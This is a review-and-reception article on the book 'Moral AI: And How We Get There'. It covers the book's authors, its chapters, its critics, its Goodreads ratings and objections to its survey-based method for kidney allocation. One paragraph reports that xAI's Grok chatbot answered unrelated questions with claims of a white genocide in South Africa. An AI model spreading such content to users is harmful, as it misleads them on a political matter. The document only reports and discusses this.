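# Reception and criticism of "Moral AI: And How We Get There"

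## The book, its authors and its argument

*Moral AI: And How We Get There* is a general introduction to the ethics of artificial intelligence by Jana Schaich Borg, a neuroscientist and data scientist, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher, and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist. Penguin published it in Britain in February 2024, in its Pelican series of non-fiction for general readers. Most of the book covers the moral problems that AI raises, including safety, privacy and bias. Towards the end, the authors propose building human moral judgment into AI, using surveys of what people think is right.

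### The authors

Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who also runs experiments, is Chauncey Stillman Distinguished Professor of Practical Ethics at Duke University. Duke's *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong* profile lists work on ethical theory, the philosophy of law and informal logic, as well as studies in moral psychology and brain science with his Moral Attitudes and Decisions Lab. He brings to the book ethics and an old question from moral psychology about what computations people perform when they reach a moral judgment. The journalist Richard Sergay, in *Can artificial intelligence help us be more moral*, interviewed all three authors before the book, when they were colleagues at Duke. Sinnott-Armstrong told him that nobody had yet worked out those computations and that he hoped computer models of people's choices would help.

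Schaich Borg has been an associate research professor in Duke's Social Science Research Institute since 2019, according to the university. She studies how people and rodents make social decisions and develops statistical methods for the large, messy data this research produces, according to Duke University's *Jana Borg* profile. She told Sergay that in one line of experiments she found that a rat will give up something it cares about to spare another rat an electric shock. She had also worked with clinical psychopaths, who could nearly always tell her the right thing to do but then did not do it. That turned her attention from what people say is right to the emotions that accompany what they do. She thinks people make most moral judgments by instinct and find the reasons afterwards, and that they judge worse when they are tired. She also worried about how to present a machine's moral advice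 so that a person with strong feelings about the case will take it in, a practical problem that an engineer might overlook.

Conitzer has since left Duke and is now a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Vincent Conitzer* profile, he is also professor of computer science and philosophy at Oxford and head of technical AI engagement at its Institute for Ethics in AI. He contributes expertise in algorithms and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's conflicting preferences into one decision. He explained to Sergay why a computer scientist should need ethics. In a standard laboratory exercise, a program moves a small cart back and forth to keep a pole upright on top of it, and the goal is clear. But a speech recogniser in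 public use can make very few errors overall and still work badly for speakers of a minority dialect, so its designers have to decide what counts as working well.

The project was already called "moral artificial intelligence", and Sinnott-Armstrong liked the name's double meaning. It can refer to AI that people use in morally acceptable ways or to AI that makes moral judgments itself. Chapters 2 to 5 of the book deal mostly with the first meaning and Chapter 6 with the second.

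### Editions

The UK hardback of *Moral AI* came out on 8 February 2024, according to the London Review Bookshop. Penguin issued an ebook and a 463-minute audiobook the same year. Booksellers disagree about when the UK paperback came out, but Penguin dates it to 2025. The US paperback followed in February 2026, according to Independent Publishers Group. Księgarnia Internetowa lists a Polish translation, *Moralna AI. Czy bać się sztucznej inteligencji* (roughly "Moral AI: should we fear artificial intelligence?").

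### The thesis and the values at stake

The authors hold that people can build and use AI safely and ethically, provided they think carefully about the values at stake. In the preface, they say they are optimistic about the technology and that they aim to point out the moral problems in its development and suggest what people can do about them.

Their introduction has a list of the basic values that AI touches. Szczęch (2025), in *Sztuczna Inteligencja*, a Polish review that goes through the book chapter by chapter, reports it with the authors' examples:

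- Safety, which people would lose along with control over their world or some part of it.
- Equality, where the worry is a risk score that treats people differently by race, wealth or gender.
- Privacy, with the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of Facebook users, as the example.
- Freedom, which surveillance can reduce, for instance by making it harder for religious movements to operate.
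- Transparency, in decisions about someone's performance at work, marks at school or access to credit.
- Freedom from deception, which deepfakes and fake news threaten when they sway politics. (The authors' own entry is just "deception"; Szczęch takes them to mean freedom from it.)

The claim that AI can be moral is therefore conditional. The authors think that AI can be safe and ethical if developers and users take these problems into account, and that nothing in its nature prevents this.

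### The seven chapters

All seven chapter titles are questions. The first is "What is AI?", and the authors begin by admitting that no definition is generally accepted. They count as AI any computer system that can take goals set by people and, reliably enough, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. The wording is close to a 2019 OECD definition, with the condition of reliability added. In *Moral AI*, his slides for a talk on the book, Conitzer notes that the authors mean to exclude straightforward computation, such as a spreadsheet formula. The authors then distinguish narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from broader systems and from artificial general intelligence, which could do every kind, and they review what current systems still do badly.

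Chapter 2 is about whether AI can be safe. It covers dangers ranging from everyday errors to human extinction, including phishing, deepfakes, military uses and people's excessive trust in machines. Conitzer says AI systems have unusual strengths and weaknesses, so they need different safety measures from those that work for people.

The chapter on privacy opens with DeepNude, a program that "undressed" people in photographs. The authors treat privacy largely as control over information about oneself. They explain that two common protections, terms of service and anonymization, fail because almost nobody reads the terms and anyone who can match one "anonymous" database against another can identify nearly everybody in them. They still conclude that AI and privacy are compatible.

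The main example in Chapter 4, on fairness, is the American courtroom, where judges deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial may consult a program's estimate of the risk that he will fail to appear or commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica accused one such program, Northpointe's COMPAS, of racial bias, and the authors explain how both sides of that dispute could be right. They distinguish distributive justice (who gets the benefits and burdens), retributive justice (whether a punishment fits the guilt) and procedural justice (whether the process is fair). Procedural justice suffers when nobody can follow how the program reached its recommendation, because a defendant then has no practical way to contest it.

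Chapter 5, on responsibility, turns on a death in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road away from any crossing. The authors go round everyone who might bear some of the blame:

- Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, had looked away from the road for several seconds, though she might not have been able to react in time anyway.
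- Herzberg herself wore dark clothes, was under the influence of drugs and was crossing where she should not have been.
- The system's designers had not allowed for people who cross in the wrong place.
- Uber had low safety standards and had ignored earlier problems.
- Arizona's government let the company test there, with little oversight, after California had stopped it from doing so.
- The AI is beyond the reach of legal penalties at its present stage, though the authors leave open whether moral sanctions might apply to it in some degree.

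Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer do not pick a culprit, but focus on the "responsibility gap" that opens when blame is spread so thinly that nobody is held responsible. Companies then lose the incentive to improve their systems, victims have trouble getting compensation, and people are tempted to blame the machine.

Chapter 6, "Can AI incorporate human morality?", contains the authors' own proposal, which the end of this section takes up.

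The question of the last chapter is "What can we do?" Companies and public bodies have written plenty of principles for moral AI, and the authors ask why developers so often build something else. Part of their answer is that the principles are not law. Developers also have little training in decisions with moral consequences, and they work against deadlines for firms that want a profitable product soon; Ethics Unwrapped, a blog at the University of Texas, picks out the start-up habit of "fail fast and fail often" as one of the chapter's targets. Nor is there any generally accepted way to measure a product's moral impact, so a firm that wanted to monitor it would not know what to track. The authors respond with five calls to action:

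1. Scale up the technical tools for developing moral AI.
2. Spread knowledge of the practices that help organisations put it into effect.
3. Train the people who make AI in its ethics. By the account in Ethics Unwrapped this takes in product managers, marketers and executives as well as engineers.
4. Bring users into the discussion.
5. Put public policy on moral AI in place.

The book's short conclusion compares AI with earlier technologies, including the spinning jenny and chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that turned out to damage the ozone layer. The authors argue that people should keep trying to judge a new technology's risks even though nobody can foresee all the harm it will do. They add that research, regulation and education still give people a say in how AI develops. The book ends with the words "AI is just along for the ride—for now."

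### Rules or examples

At the start of Chapter 6, the authors consider two ways to build human morality into a machine. In a top-down approach, programmers give the AI explicit moral rules, or a whole moral theory, to apply to cases. In a bottom-up approach, they give it no rules and have it learn from many examples of human decisions.

The best-known top-down scheme is Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless that would break the first law, and the third requires it to protect its own existence unless that would break either of the others. The authors find the laws an interesting start but far too limited for the situations an AI will face. Ranking the laws settles conflicts between them, but it doesn't help when a single duty requires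 incompatible actions, as in one of the authors' examples, where a surgeon has two patients who both need the only available kidney.

A full moral theory might do better than three laws, but then someone has to choose the theory. Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences for everyone's welfare, while deontologists hold that some duties bind whatever the consequences. If Nazis came to the door of a family hiding a Jewish family in the basement, a utilitarian AI would tell the hosts to lie, and an AI with an absolute rule against lying would tell them not to. Programmers could add an exception for this case, but the authors think the exceptions would never end. Duties also conflict in ways that programmers cannot list in advance, as when a judge cannot keep a possibly dangerous defendant in jail without harming his innocent family. The authors argue that people cannot rely on a machine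 to reach acceptable conclusions unless it has a general method for settling such conflicts in new situations.

Two remarks in Sergay's interviews illustrate the difficulty. Sinnott-Armstrong gave the example of a machine with a single, attractive-sounding instruction, to minimise harm in the world. It could do that by killing everybody, since there would be much less harm with no people around. Conitzer said that students leave an ethics course with a better sense of which considerations matter and why, but seldom with the formula a programmer needs. Telling an algorithm to give "some" priority to patients with more years left to live is no use, because the code has to specify how much those years count against everything else.

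Learning from examples avoids having to write the formula down, but the book identifies other problems with it, according to Ethics Unwrapped. There may be too little data, or data of the wrong kind, and it is hard to know what the right kind would be. A dataset is also likely to leave out many of the details a person uses to decide a complicated case. Some of the people whose decisions the machine learns from hold moral views that others find repugnant. The result is also opaque, because an AI that has learned its morality from thousands of cases will have difficulty explaining why it reached one conclusion and not another. This is the same complaint as the one about courtroom software in Chapter 4, now applied to the moral judgment itself.

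Conitzer summarizes the book's method as "neither top-down nor bottom-up but a hybrid". People say which features of a case are morally relevant, and a model learns from their choices how much weight each feature carries. The worked example is the allocation of donor kidneys.

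## What reviewers and readers praised, and where they found the book thin

*Moral AI* has had few published reviews. *Nature* ran a notice, and Penguin reprints one sentence of it. In *A Faustian fable*, published in the *Times Literary Supplement* on 2 August 2024, the science writer Philip Ball (2024) reviewed the book alongside Shannon Vallor's *The AI Mirror*, Eve Herold's *Robots and the People Who Love Them* and Neil D. Lawrence's *The Atomic Human*. Two more reviews appeared in 2025, one on the University of Texas blog Ethics Unwrapped and an eight-page one in the Polish journal *Teologia i Moralność* ("Theology and Morality") by Damian Szczęch, a doctoral student in philosophy at the Catholic University of Lublin. The *Journal of Human Values* published a five-page review, *Book review* (2026), in May 2026.

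In the sentence Penguin reprints, the *Nature* reviewer calls the book "a stimulating analysis of moral dilemmas in AI" and lists the fields its news items come from, including art, law, medicine and the military. "Stimulating" is the only judgment in the sentence. Publishers tend to quote the most favorable sentence in a review, so this one shows little more than that the reviewer liked something about the book.

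### Endorsements

Penguin prints the *Nature* sentence alongside five endorsements. Independent Publishers Group, the US distributor, misleadingly lists all six under "Reviews". The endorsements come from the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Peter Railton, the computer scientist Francesca Rossi, the physician and medical ethicist Joseph J. Fins, and Abhishek Gupta, who worked on AI ethics.

An endorsement is weaker evidence than a review because publishers ask people who are likely to be sympathetic. Anyone who dislikes the book can decline without the public hearing about it, and nobody expects those who accept to list its faults. Almost any book by three well-connected professors would have five warm endorsements, so the five for "Moral AI" don't show how opinion divides.

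Savulescu finds the book practical and "peppered with lively examples". Railton thinks AI calls for several kinds of expertise at once and that these authors have them. Fins praises the writing and the lack of hyperbole, and says the book should be required reading for all humans "and generations of ChatGPTs". Gupta recommends it both to beginners and to people who want a fresh perspective. Rossi goes furthest, saying she believes the book gives "the best answer" to whether people can build and use AI ethically, which is yes, if everyone makes an effort. Neither Ethics Unwrapped nor Szczęch praises the book so strongly.

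### Clarity, balance and examples

Praise for the book's clear writing has the best support, because even Szczęch, the book's severest critic, agrees with it while objecting to nearly everything else. The reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped call the book accessible to a wide audience and "thorough without being exhaustive", adding that an exhaustive book would need a few hundred more pages. They think the first chapter will help newcomers, and they strongly recommend the book.

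The reviewers finished the book in May 2025, on a day when the news was about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. People who asked Grok about sport or knitting were getting replies that supported the claim that white farmers in South Africa were the victims of a genocide. The company blamed a rogue employee. The reviewers took the episode as an example of the authors' warning in Chapter 2 that AI can spread false information very fast. The authors had finished writing more than a year earlier, so this is a modest but fitting compliment for an introductory book.

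Independent praise for the book's balance and mix of disciplines comes mainly from ordinary readers. The Goodreads page for the Polish edition, *Moralna AI. Czy bać się sztucznej inteligencji* (2024), has reader comments in several languages. Morgan Holdsworth was glad to see authors "from vastly different fields" working together and found the discussion balanced and nuanced. A Swedish reader thought the authors avoided both excessive faith in the technology and prophecies of doom. James Hendrickson called the book very accessible and liked that the authors raise issues most people haven't thought of, even where they have no perfect answer.

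Ethics Unwrapped praises the end of the book most, calling the discussion of kidney allocation in Chapter 6 "potentially helpful" and the final chapter, on what companies and governments should do, "a very useful contribution". The reviewers heartily agree with the book that training for AI developers should draw on behavioural ethics, the study of why people make the moral choices they do. Their agreement is unsurprising, since behavioural ethics is Ethics Unwrapped's own subject and the review directs readers to its introductory video.

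### Szczęch's case

Szczęch's main complaint is that the book treats most topics superficially, with no clear connection to moral AI. He sees Chapters 1 to 5 as loosely related digressions that serve as a pretext for a brief account of the authors' own research in Chapter 6 and for the appeals to developers in Chapter 7.

The page counts are Szczęch's best evidence. He considers Chapter 6 the most important in the book and finds its idea of a "democratic ethics" for machines novel, but at 25 pages it is also the shortest; the longest part has 41. Only about 15 of those pages, 173 to 187, deal with how to build morality into an AI. That is about 6 per cent of the 236 pages of text, excluding notes and index, in a book subtitled *And How We Get There*. Szczęch also doubts the survey method, and asks why the authors chose this approach and what makes it better than others. They partly answer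 this a few pages earlier, where they explain what is wrong with programming rules into a machine and with letting it learn from examples alone, but 15 pages leave little room to defend their own approach.

The charge that the earlier chapters are loosely connected is weaker. Safety, privacy and equality are all on the introduction's list of values, and each has its own chapter, so the book does have a plan. Szczęch makes a stronger case that the authors raise ideas without developing them. In Chapter 1 they distinguish narrow AI from general AI, but afterwards they write only of "AI". He suggests they could have used the distinction to say that only a fully general AI might become a moral agent and that everything else is a tool. In Chapter 4 they say it matters whether a program's recommendations violate retributive justice, but they don't pursue the point. They also don't say which ethical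 theory their list of basic values rests on. The preface promises suggestions that people can act on, but Szczęch finds these only in Chapter 7.

The Ethics Unwrapped review is closer to Szczęch's on these chapters than its praise suggests. Its reviewers call the chapters on privacy, bias and responsibility "thorough and well done", but say they will not discuss them further because they "plow familiar soil well-turned by others". Both reviews find little in Chapters 3 to 5 that an informed reader would not already know, and both locate the book's own contribution in the last two chapters. They disagree about whether familiarity is a fault. In Chapter 5, for example, the authors examine six candidates for blame after the fatal Uber crash. A reader new to the problem will find this thorough, but a philosopher of responsibility will notice that the authors never decide between the candidates.

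#### The questions in the introduction

In the introduction the authors list questions that people need to answer to understand AI, and they say that the next chapter will take them up. Szczęch complains that it does not. The questions are:

- When does a computer program become AI?
- Is AI really intelligence?
- Can it be conscious?
- Can it be creative, or does it only follow instructions mindlessly?
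- Can it do new things, or only tasks that people did before?
- Which kinds of action can it perform, and which can it not?
- Could it become more intelligent than humans?

Szczęch's own summary of Chapter 1 shows that his complaint goes too far. The authors define AI there, which at least begins to answer his first question. They say it is hard to tell whether large language models understand the things they give correct answers about, which bears on his second. They answer the question about what AI can do at some length by listing its weaknesses: current systems lack common sense, do not understand emotions or social relations, cannot learn from a few examples, cope badly with the physical world and cannot make plans with many steps. Szczęch reports that they also say outright that they will not settle whether AI is conscious or autonomous. His objection still holds for creativity, novelty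 and superhuman intelligence.

Min Lee, a Goodreads reader, predicted in June 2024 that books like this would age, and the book's list of AI's weaknesses has aged. The item about planning is out of date because AI agents now carry out long, multi-step software tasks.

Szczęch also objects that *Moral AI*'s list measures AI against a simplified human being. The book counts empathy and a grasp of social and cultural relations among the things AI lacks, but the same gesture means different things in different cultures, and many people on the autism spectrum find these things difficult and are no less human for it. Szczęch asks whether an AI need only have the traits of some people or must match a general ideal. The book needs an answer to this because it proposes to build human morality into machines.

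#### Vocabulary

The title of Szczęch's review translates as "Artificial Intelligence: moral or positive?", a contrast that matches one of his complaints about the book's wording. On page 189, the authors ask what people must do to make sure that AI's impact on their lives is ethical. Szczęch says the context calls for "beneficial", arguing that a technology can change daily life a great deal and still be morally neutral.

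In the same chapter, the authors argue that nobody can build an AI without assumptions about right and wrong, because every system's actions have morally significant effects. If that is correct, no AI is neutral in the way Szczęch supposes, and the disagreement is more about substance than wording. "Beneficial" would also be too narrow for what the authors discuss. A program that advises judges on bail could reduce crime, and so benefit most people, while treating one group of defendants unfairly. The authors count that unfairness as a moral failure, and it would remain one however large the benefit.

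Szczęch's other point about language is harder to answer. He says the authors use "moral AI" without specifying whether they mean the tool, the way people use it or the process of making it. Some of the ambiguity is deliberate, since Sinnott-Armstrong liked the double meaning of the name. But blame depends on which one is meant. For example, Szczęch considers bias in a dataset to be a morally neutral error in itself, while a person who trains a system on badly chosen data is guilty if they did so knowingly or through negligence. If they did it unintentionally, the system still needs correcting, though perhaps nobody is at fault. He also says the authors repeatedly write as if AI were a conscious agent, after declining to say whether it is one.

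#### The intended reader

Szczęch cannot tell who the book is for. The basic concepts and very general account of how AI works suggest it is for beginners, but the calls to action in Chapter 7 address people who make AI, who don't need such an introduction. Chapter 6, which describes completed and proposed studies, seems to him meant for researchers. He concludes that parts of the book will suit beginners and that everyone else can concentrate on the last two chapters.

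### How far the aims of a primer answer him

Penguin describes the book as "an essential primer for any thinking person". If we accept that description, much of Szczęch's criticism no longer applies, because a primer is supposed to cover familiar ground, and Chapters 1 to 5 are not meant for specialists who learn nothing from them. The intended readers include people with no technical training, who still use AI products and vote for the people who regulate them. Two of the five calls to action, on involving users and on public policy, concern these readers directly. Szczęch's puzzle still applies to the other three, which are for developers.

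His remaining complaints apply to readers at any level, and some are more serious for beginners. A newcomer may take a loose use of "ethical", or a sentence in which AI seems to have intentions, as the proper way to talk, whereas an expert can correct it without thinking. Questions that the introduction raises and the book then leaves alone are a similar problem. The publicity made this worse. AudiobooksNow's description of the audiobook opens by asking whether robots should ever be considered free and whether computers will "transcend human intelligence", and Szczęch says the authors never take up the second question.

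Calling the book a primer does not justify giving its new and contestable proposal only 15 pages, either. An introduction can leave out its authors' own research, or include it and explain it properly. *Moral AI* includes the proposal but covers it at a length that suits a survey of other people's views. Beginners cannot tell how unusual the proposal is, and experts get too little detail to judge it.

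### Readers' ratings

The Goodreads page for *Moralna AI. Czy bać się sztucznej inteligencji*, with comments up to the end of December 2025, shows 102 ratings with a mean of about 3.7: 12 of five stars, 50 of four, 34 of three, 6 of two and none of one. This is weak evidence, since people who rate a book on Goodreads are not a representative sample of its readers, and one says, perhaps jokingly, that he gave four stars to stick to the average. The written comments also need to be read with care. A Polish reader marks her recommendation as an advertising collaboration with the Polish publisher, and another comment is the publisher's blurb. A third, very favourable comment covers the blurb's topics in the same order and calls the book an "essential primer".

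The critical comments are more useful because they resemble Szczęch's complaint, and at least three of the readers wrote theirs before he published it. Jurgen Appelo found plenty of dilemmas in the book but wrote that "there wasn't much on actually achieving ethical AI"; he says he read a few chapters and skimmed most of it. A reader called Frederic wanted more debate on whether to build moral AI from the top down or from the bottom up, which he says the authors cover only superficially in a single chapter. Mikey B. found the concepts very high-level and would have liked more specific information.

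Readers also disagree about who the book is for. One recommends it to business leaders and to people in law, public policy and risk management. Alfie Davies-Farrow, who follows technology news and listened to the audiobook, found it dry and decided it was for "serious nerds" with a deep interest in machine learning and data science. He gave it two stars but guessed that an objective review would give three or four. He thought the authors took their time over how to put morality into AI and found the treatment too long, whereas Szczęch and others found it too short.

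Nearly everyone who mentions the book's concrete cases likes them. Davies-Farrow gave the book two stars, both for its real-world examples, especially the Uber crash. In *Moral AI and How we het there* (June 2026), a blogger who mostly covers fiction gave it three stars. The blogger skimmed parts of the book and thought the sections on military AI, the Uber crash and kidney transplants were the best. On Goodreads, a reader called Arvind thought the book could be better structured and had to regroup its problems and solutions for himself, but he found the kidney case a stimulating source of ideas for solutions.

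## Objections to building AI morality from surveys of human judgment

In little more than a paragraph, Szczęch raises five objections to the hybrid approach that *Moral AI* proposes in Chapter 6. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) had already set out the same method and answered some of these objections.

### The kidney method

Hospitals have fewer donor kidneys than patients who need them, so somebody has to choose who gets one. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg start by asking a large and varied group open questions about which facts about a patient should affect that choice. They also ask which facts should not, so that the model can leave out whatever people regard as bias. They then merge duplicates, clarify vague answers, add features that ethicists have proposed and check the edited list with new participants. In their early results, nearly everyone accepted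 urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of a successful transplant, and the vast majority ruled out race, gender, religion and wealth. People disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependants.

A second group then makes pairwise comparisons, choosing which of two patients should get the kidney when some features favour one patient and some the other. A statistical model uses these choices to work out the weights for each feature that best predict what each person will say. The researchers don't ask people for the weights directly because people seem to be better at saying which features matter than how much they matter. According to Szczęch, the researchers say they used only explainable methods, which let people see how far each feature affected a decision.

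A model of people's actual choices would repeat their mistakes. The authors therefore want to predict idealised judgment, which is how a person would judge if better informed and free of confusion and bias. To correct for ignorance, they propose testing what respondents know about transplants, giving them the information they lack and repeating the comparisons. Any difference between the two rounds is an estimate of how ignorance affected the first. To detect confusion, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest describing patients by three, six or nine features and checking whether someone gives a feature great weight only when there are many. To correct for bias, they would hide attributes such as race, then compare the chances of a transplant for otherwise similar black and white patients, because a postcode can act as a proxy for race.

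The authors call the result an "artificial improved democracy". It is democratic because it is based on surveys of the public, improved because it corrects common errors, and artificial because a program carries it out. It is meant to advise. The 2021 paper gives the example of a transplant surgeon who is woken at 3 a.m. and has a few minutes to pick a patient. A corrected model of the surgeon's own judgments could confirm the choice or give the surgeon a reason to stop and think. In *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, slides for a talk given after the book came out, Schaich Borg calls such a personal model a "moral GPS", which its user trains and corrects when calm and rested.

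### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the model works. Patient A would gain 15 years of life from the kidney and has no dependants. Patient B would gain 8 years and has two. The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results to give each patient a score. If *d* is A's score minus B's, then

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

If a year of life has a weight of 0.10 and a dependant a weight of 0.5, A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8, so *d* is −0.3 and the model predicts that people will choose A 43 per cent of the time. If the respondents then learn more about how patients' families cope, and the weight of a dependant falls to 0.2, B's score drops to 1.2 and *d* becomes 0.3. The predicted rate of choosing A rises to 57 per cent, so the system now recommends A instead of B.

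The authors would count this as correcting an error. But rewording the question could lower the same weight by the same amount, and the model's output would look identical. The method therefore needs a way to tell a better-informed answer from one that is merely different, which is why Szczęch's first objection matters.

### Wording, order and information

Szczęch says that the wording and order of questions affect survey results, and that the way researchers supply missing knowledge affects people's later answers. There is little dispute about wording and order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites earlier research in which both shifted people's moral judgments. In a small survey reported in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different wording.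 The average rating moved by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, though the difference was statistically significant for only one pair. A survey this small shows that the effect can be large but provides very little evidence of how common it is.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that people's judgments of the same act vary from day to day and with how the act is framed. They propose measuring these effects so that an AI can predict what people would say if they had seen both versions of a question. This is a reasonable partial answer, since researchers can vary the wording and order of a question as often as they like.

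Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's paper does not deal with how information is presented to respondents. It models its correction for ignorance on an argument by Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who held in 1972 that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. But a lesson on the death penalty that opens with a wrongful execution may have a different effect from one that opens with a murder, even if both give the same facts. The paper requires only that the new information be relevant and that respondents see it as relevant. A stricter test, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not propose, would be to write several lessons with the same content and accept a change of judgment as a correction only if every lesson produces it.

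People also change their answers when the wording stays the same. The book's three authors and their colleagues found this in their own research on the method, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). They gave participants 60 comparisons between kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled. The team recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and analysed the 19 and 52, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers.

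In the second study, participants hardly ever changed their answers to the easy cases. In the three controversial cases, they went against their usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time, and only five of the 52 were consistent on all six repeated cases. Haste does not seem to explain this, because the unusual answers took longer on average. People wavered most when their weights gave the two patients similar scores.

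The formula in the worked example already allows for some wavering, since a person with a 43 per cent chance of choosing A will sometimes choose A and sometimes B, with no change in the weights. A change in the weights themselves would be more serious. Boerstler and colleagues tested for this by fitting a separate model to each session. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of all possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent. For simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule, the figure was 89 per cent. The team takes the gap between 80 and 89 per cent as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated respondents never wavered, so a real person with steady weights who sometimes wavered on close comparisons would also have scored below 89 per cent.

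*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up by much the same team, analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. The models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable, and predictions for the least stable group usually got worse over time. Other participants relied increasingly on the feature they cared about most. They might have been tired or working out what they really thought, and their choices alone do not show which. The team asks whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither.

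Idealised judgment depends on the answer, because nobody can correct a judgment without knowing which changes are improvements. The researchers kept the wording constant, so these two studies do not test Szczęch's claim about wording. They also did not separate the effect of order from the effect of time. The studies show, however, that a single survey is a poor basis for the weights. Boerstler and colleagues make the same point, and advise against setting policy on matters as grave as kidney allocation from studies that do not check whether people's answers change.

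### Whether weights describe how people choose

Szczęch does not question adding up weighted features, but the book's authors and their colleagues have. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public and asked each to talk through three comparisons between kidney patients. Half the participants applied thresholds to a feature or transformed it in some other way. Some, for example, considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many.

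That changes the result of the worked example. If the weight of 0.5 applies once, for having any dependants at all, B scores 1.3 instead of 1.8 and the chance of choosing A rises from 43 to 55 per cent. The change comes from correcting the model's description of how people count dependants, not from anyone caring less about them. Other interviewees gave a feature more or less weight depending on the rest of the case, for example by counting children only if they were young. Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion while explaining it, and six were unsure of their judgments.

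Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had expected something like this. They mock subtracting four kilograms of fault from five kilograms of dependants, and note that having many children may count for little if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. They hoped that machine learning would pick up more of these interactions than people can. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025), again co-written by the book's three authors, presents a model that first learns how a person simplifies each feature and then combines the simplified features into a choice. It predicted kidney choices at least as well as earlier models.

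This answers much of the interview study's criticism, at least for predicting what people choose, but it leaves open whether an idealised judgment would keep the simplification. People who treat one child and four children alike may be expressing a value, as one interviewee did in saying that the suffering was enormous either way. Or they may be taking a shortcut to get through a hard question faster, which the corrected model ought to drop.

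### Replication and culture

Szczęch argues that a model made in this way will be impossible to reproduce and will depend strictly on the culture of the place where researchers made it. The first claim is too strong. Like respondents in the earlier surveys, the interviewees almost all ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation but disagreed about dependants and criminal records. The small study of 2024 and the much larger one of 2025 also found similar rates of instability. The differences between sessions suggest that an individual's weights are harder to reproduce.

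He is probably right about culture, but the objection is less damaging than he implies. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that a different sample might give different results. They also suggest comparing models of whole groups, which might explain why people in the United States and Britain judge some issues differently. They say they need not assume that the moral judgments they collect are universal, so finding that those judgments vary would not refute them. A hospital in Ohio that wants advice in line with local values needs a model of local values. Selling that same model to a hospital in Lublin would be a problem. It is unknown how much models of the two places would differ, because all the interviewees and most of Boerstler's participants lived in the United States.

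### Whether "better" assumes one true ethics

*Moral AI* says that a system based on idealised judgment will still make errors but will be better than one based on people's actual judgments or one with no morality. Szczęch objects that this tacitly assumes there is one true ethics, because otherwise idealised judgments could not be closer to the truth than actual ones.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have a good reply that does not require a single true ethics. Most people, including many who deny that there are moral facts, agree that a moral judgment should not rest on ignorance, confusion or bias, and they criticise their opponents on those grounds. Correcting such errors therefore holds people to standards they already accept. Two people could go through the whole process and still disagree about who should get the kidney, but each would have improved their judgment by their own standards.

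The paper weakens this defence by adding a second one, that ideal observers (judges who are informed, rational and impartial) can be mistaken but still provide evidence of what is morally right or wrong. Such evidence seems to require a moral truth of some kind, though not necessarily a complete ethical theory. The authors could drop the second defence and keep the method.

Szczęch's suspicion is harder to dismiss when the system combines different people's judgments. If two well-informed respondents disagree, their own standards no longer determine what the group's model should recommend. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say there are several competing ways to aggregate individual models and that it is unclear which is best. Choosing one involves a further judgment about fairness that the surveys do not provide.

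### Choosing between A and B

Szczęch also thinks the choice is a false dilemma. He argues that giving the kidney to A is neither better nor worse than giving it to B, and that either is infinitely better than doing nothing. He thinks people appeal to values mainly to rationalise what they do.

In the kidney surveys on the team's website, participants who did not want to pick either patient could flip a coin, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use those answers to learn which differences people regard as significant. A model can therefore record a tie. But Flanigan and Si (2026) explain in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that a coin flip may mean either that a person is indifferent, as between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag, or that they are torn, as between saving a thousand strangers and their own mother. A survey that forces an answer hides both states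 and may lead people to respond arbitrarily. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision cut the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when the report did not specify whether they were indifferent or torn.

Another reply to Szczęch, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not make, is that one rule for making thousands of choices between A and B could be better or worse than another even if every single choice were a tie. A hospital that broke every tie in favour of white patients would be acting wrongly, although no single decision would show it. Doing nothing is not a serious alternative either, since a kidney that nobody receives goes to waste.

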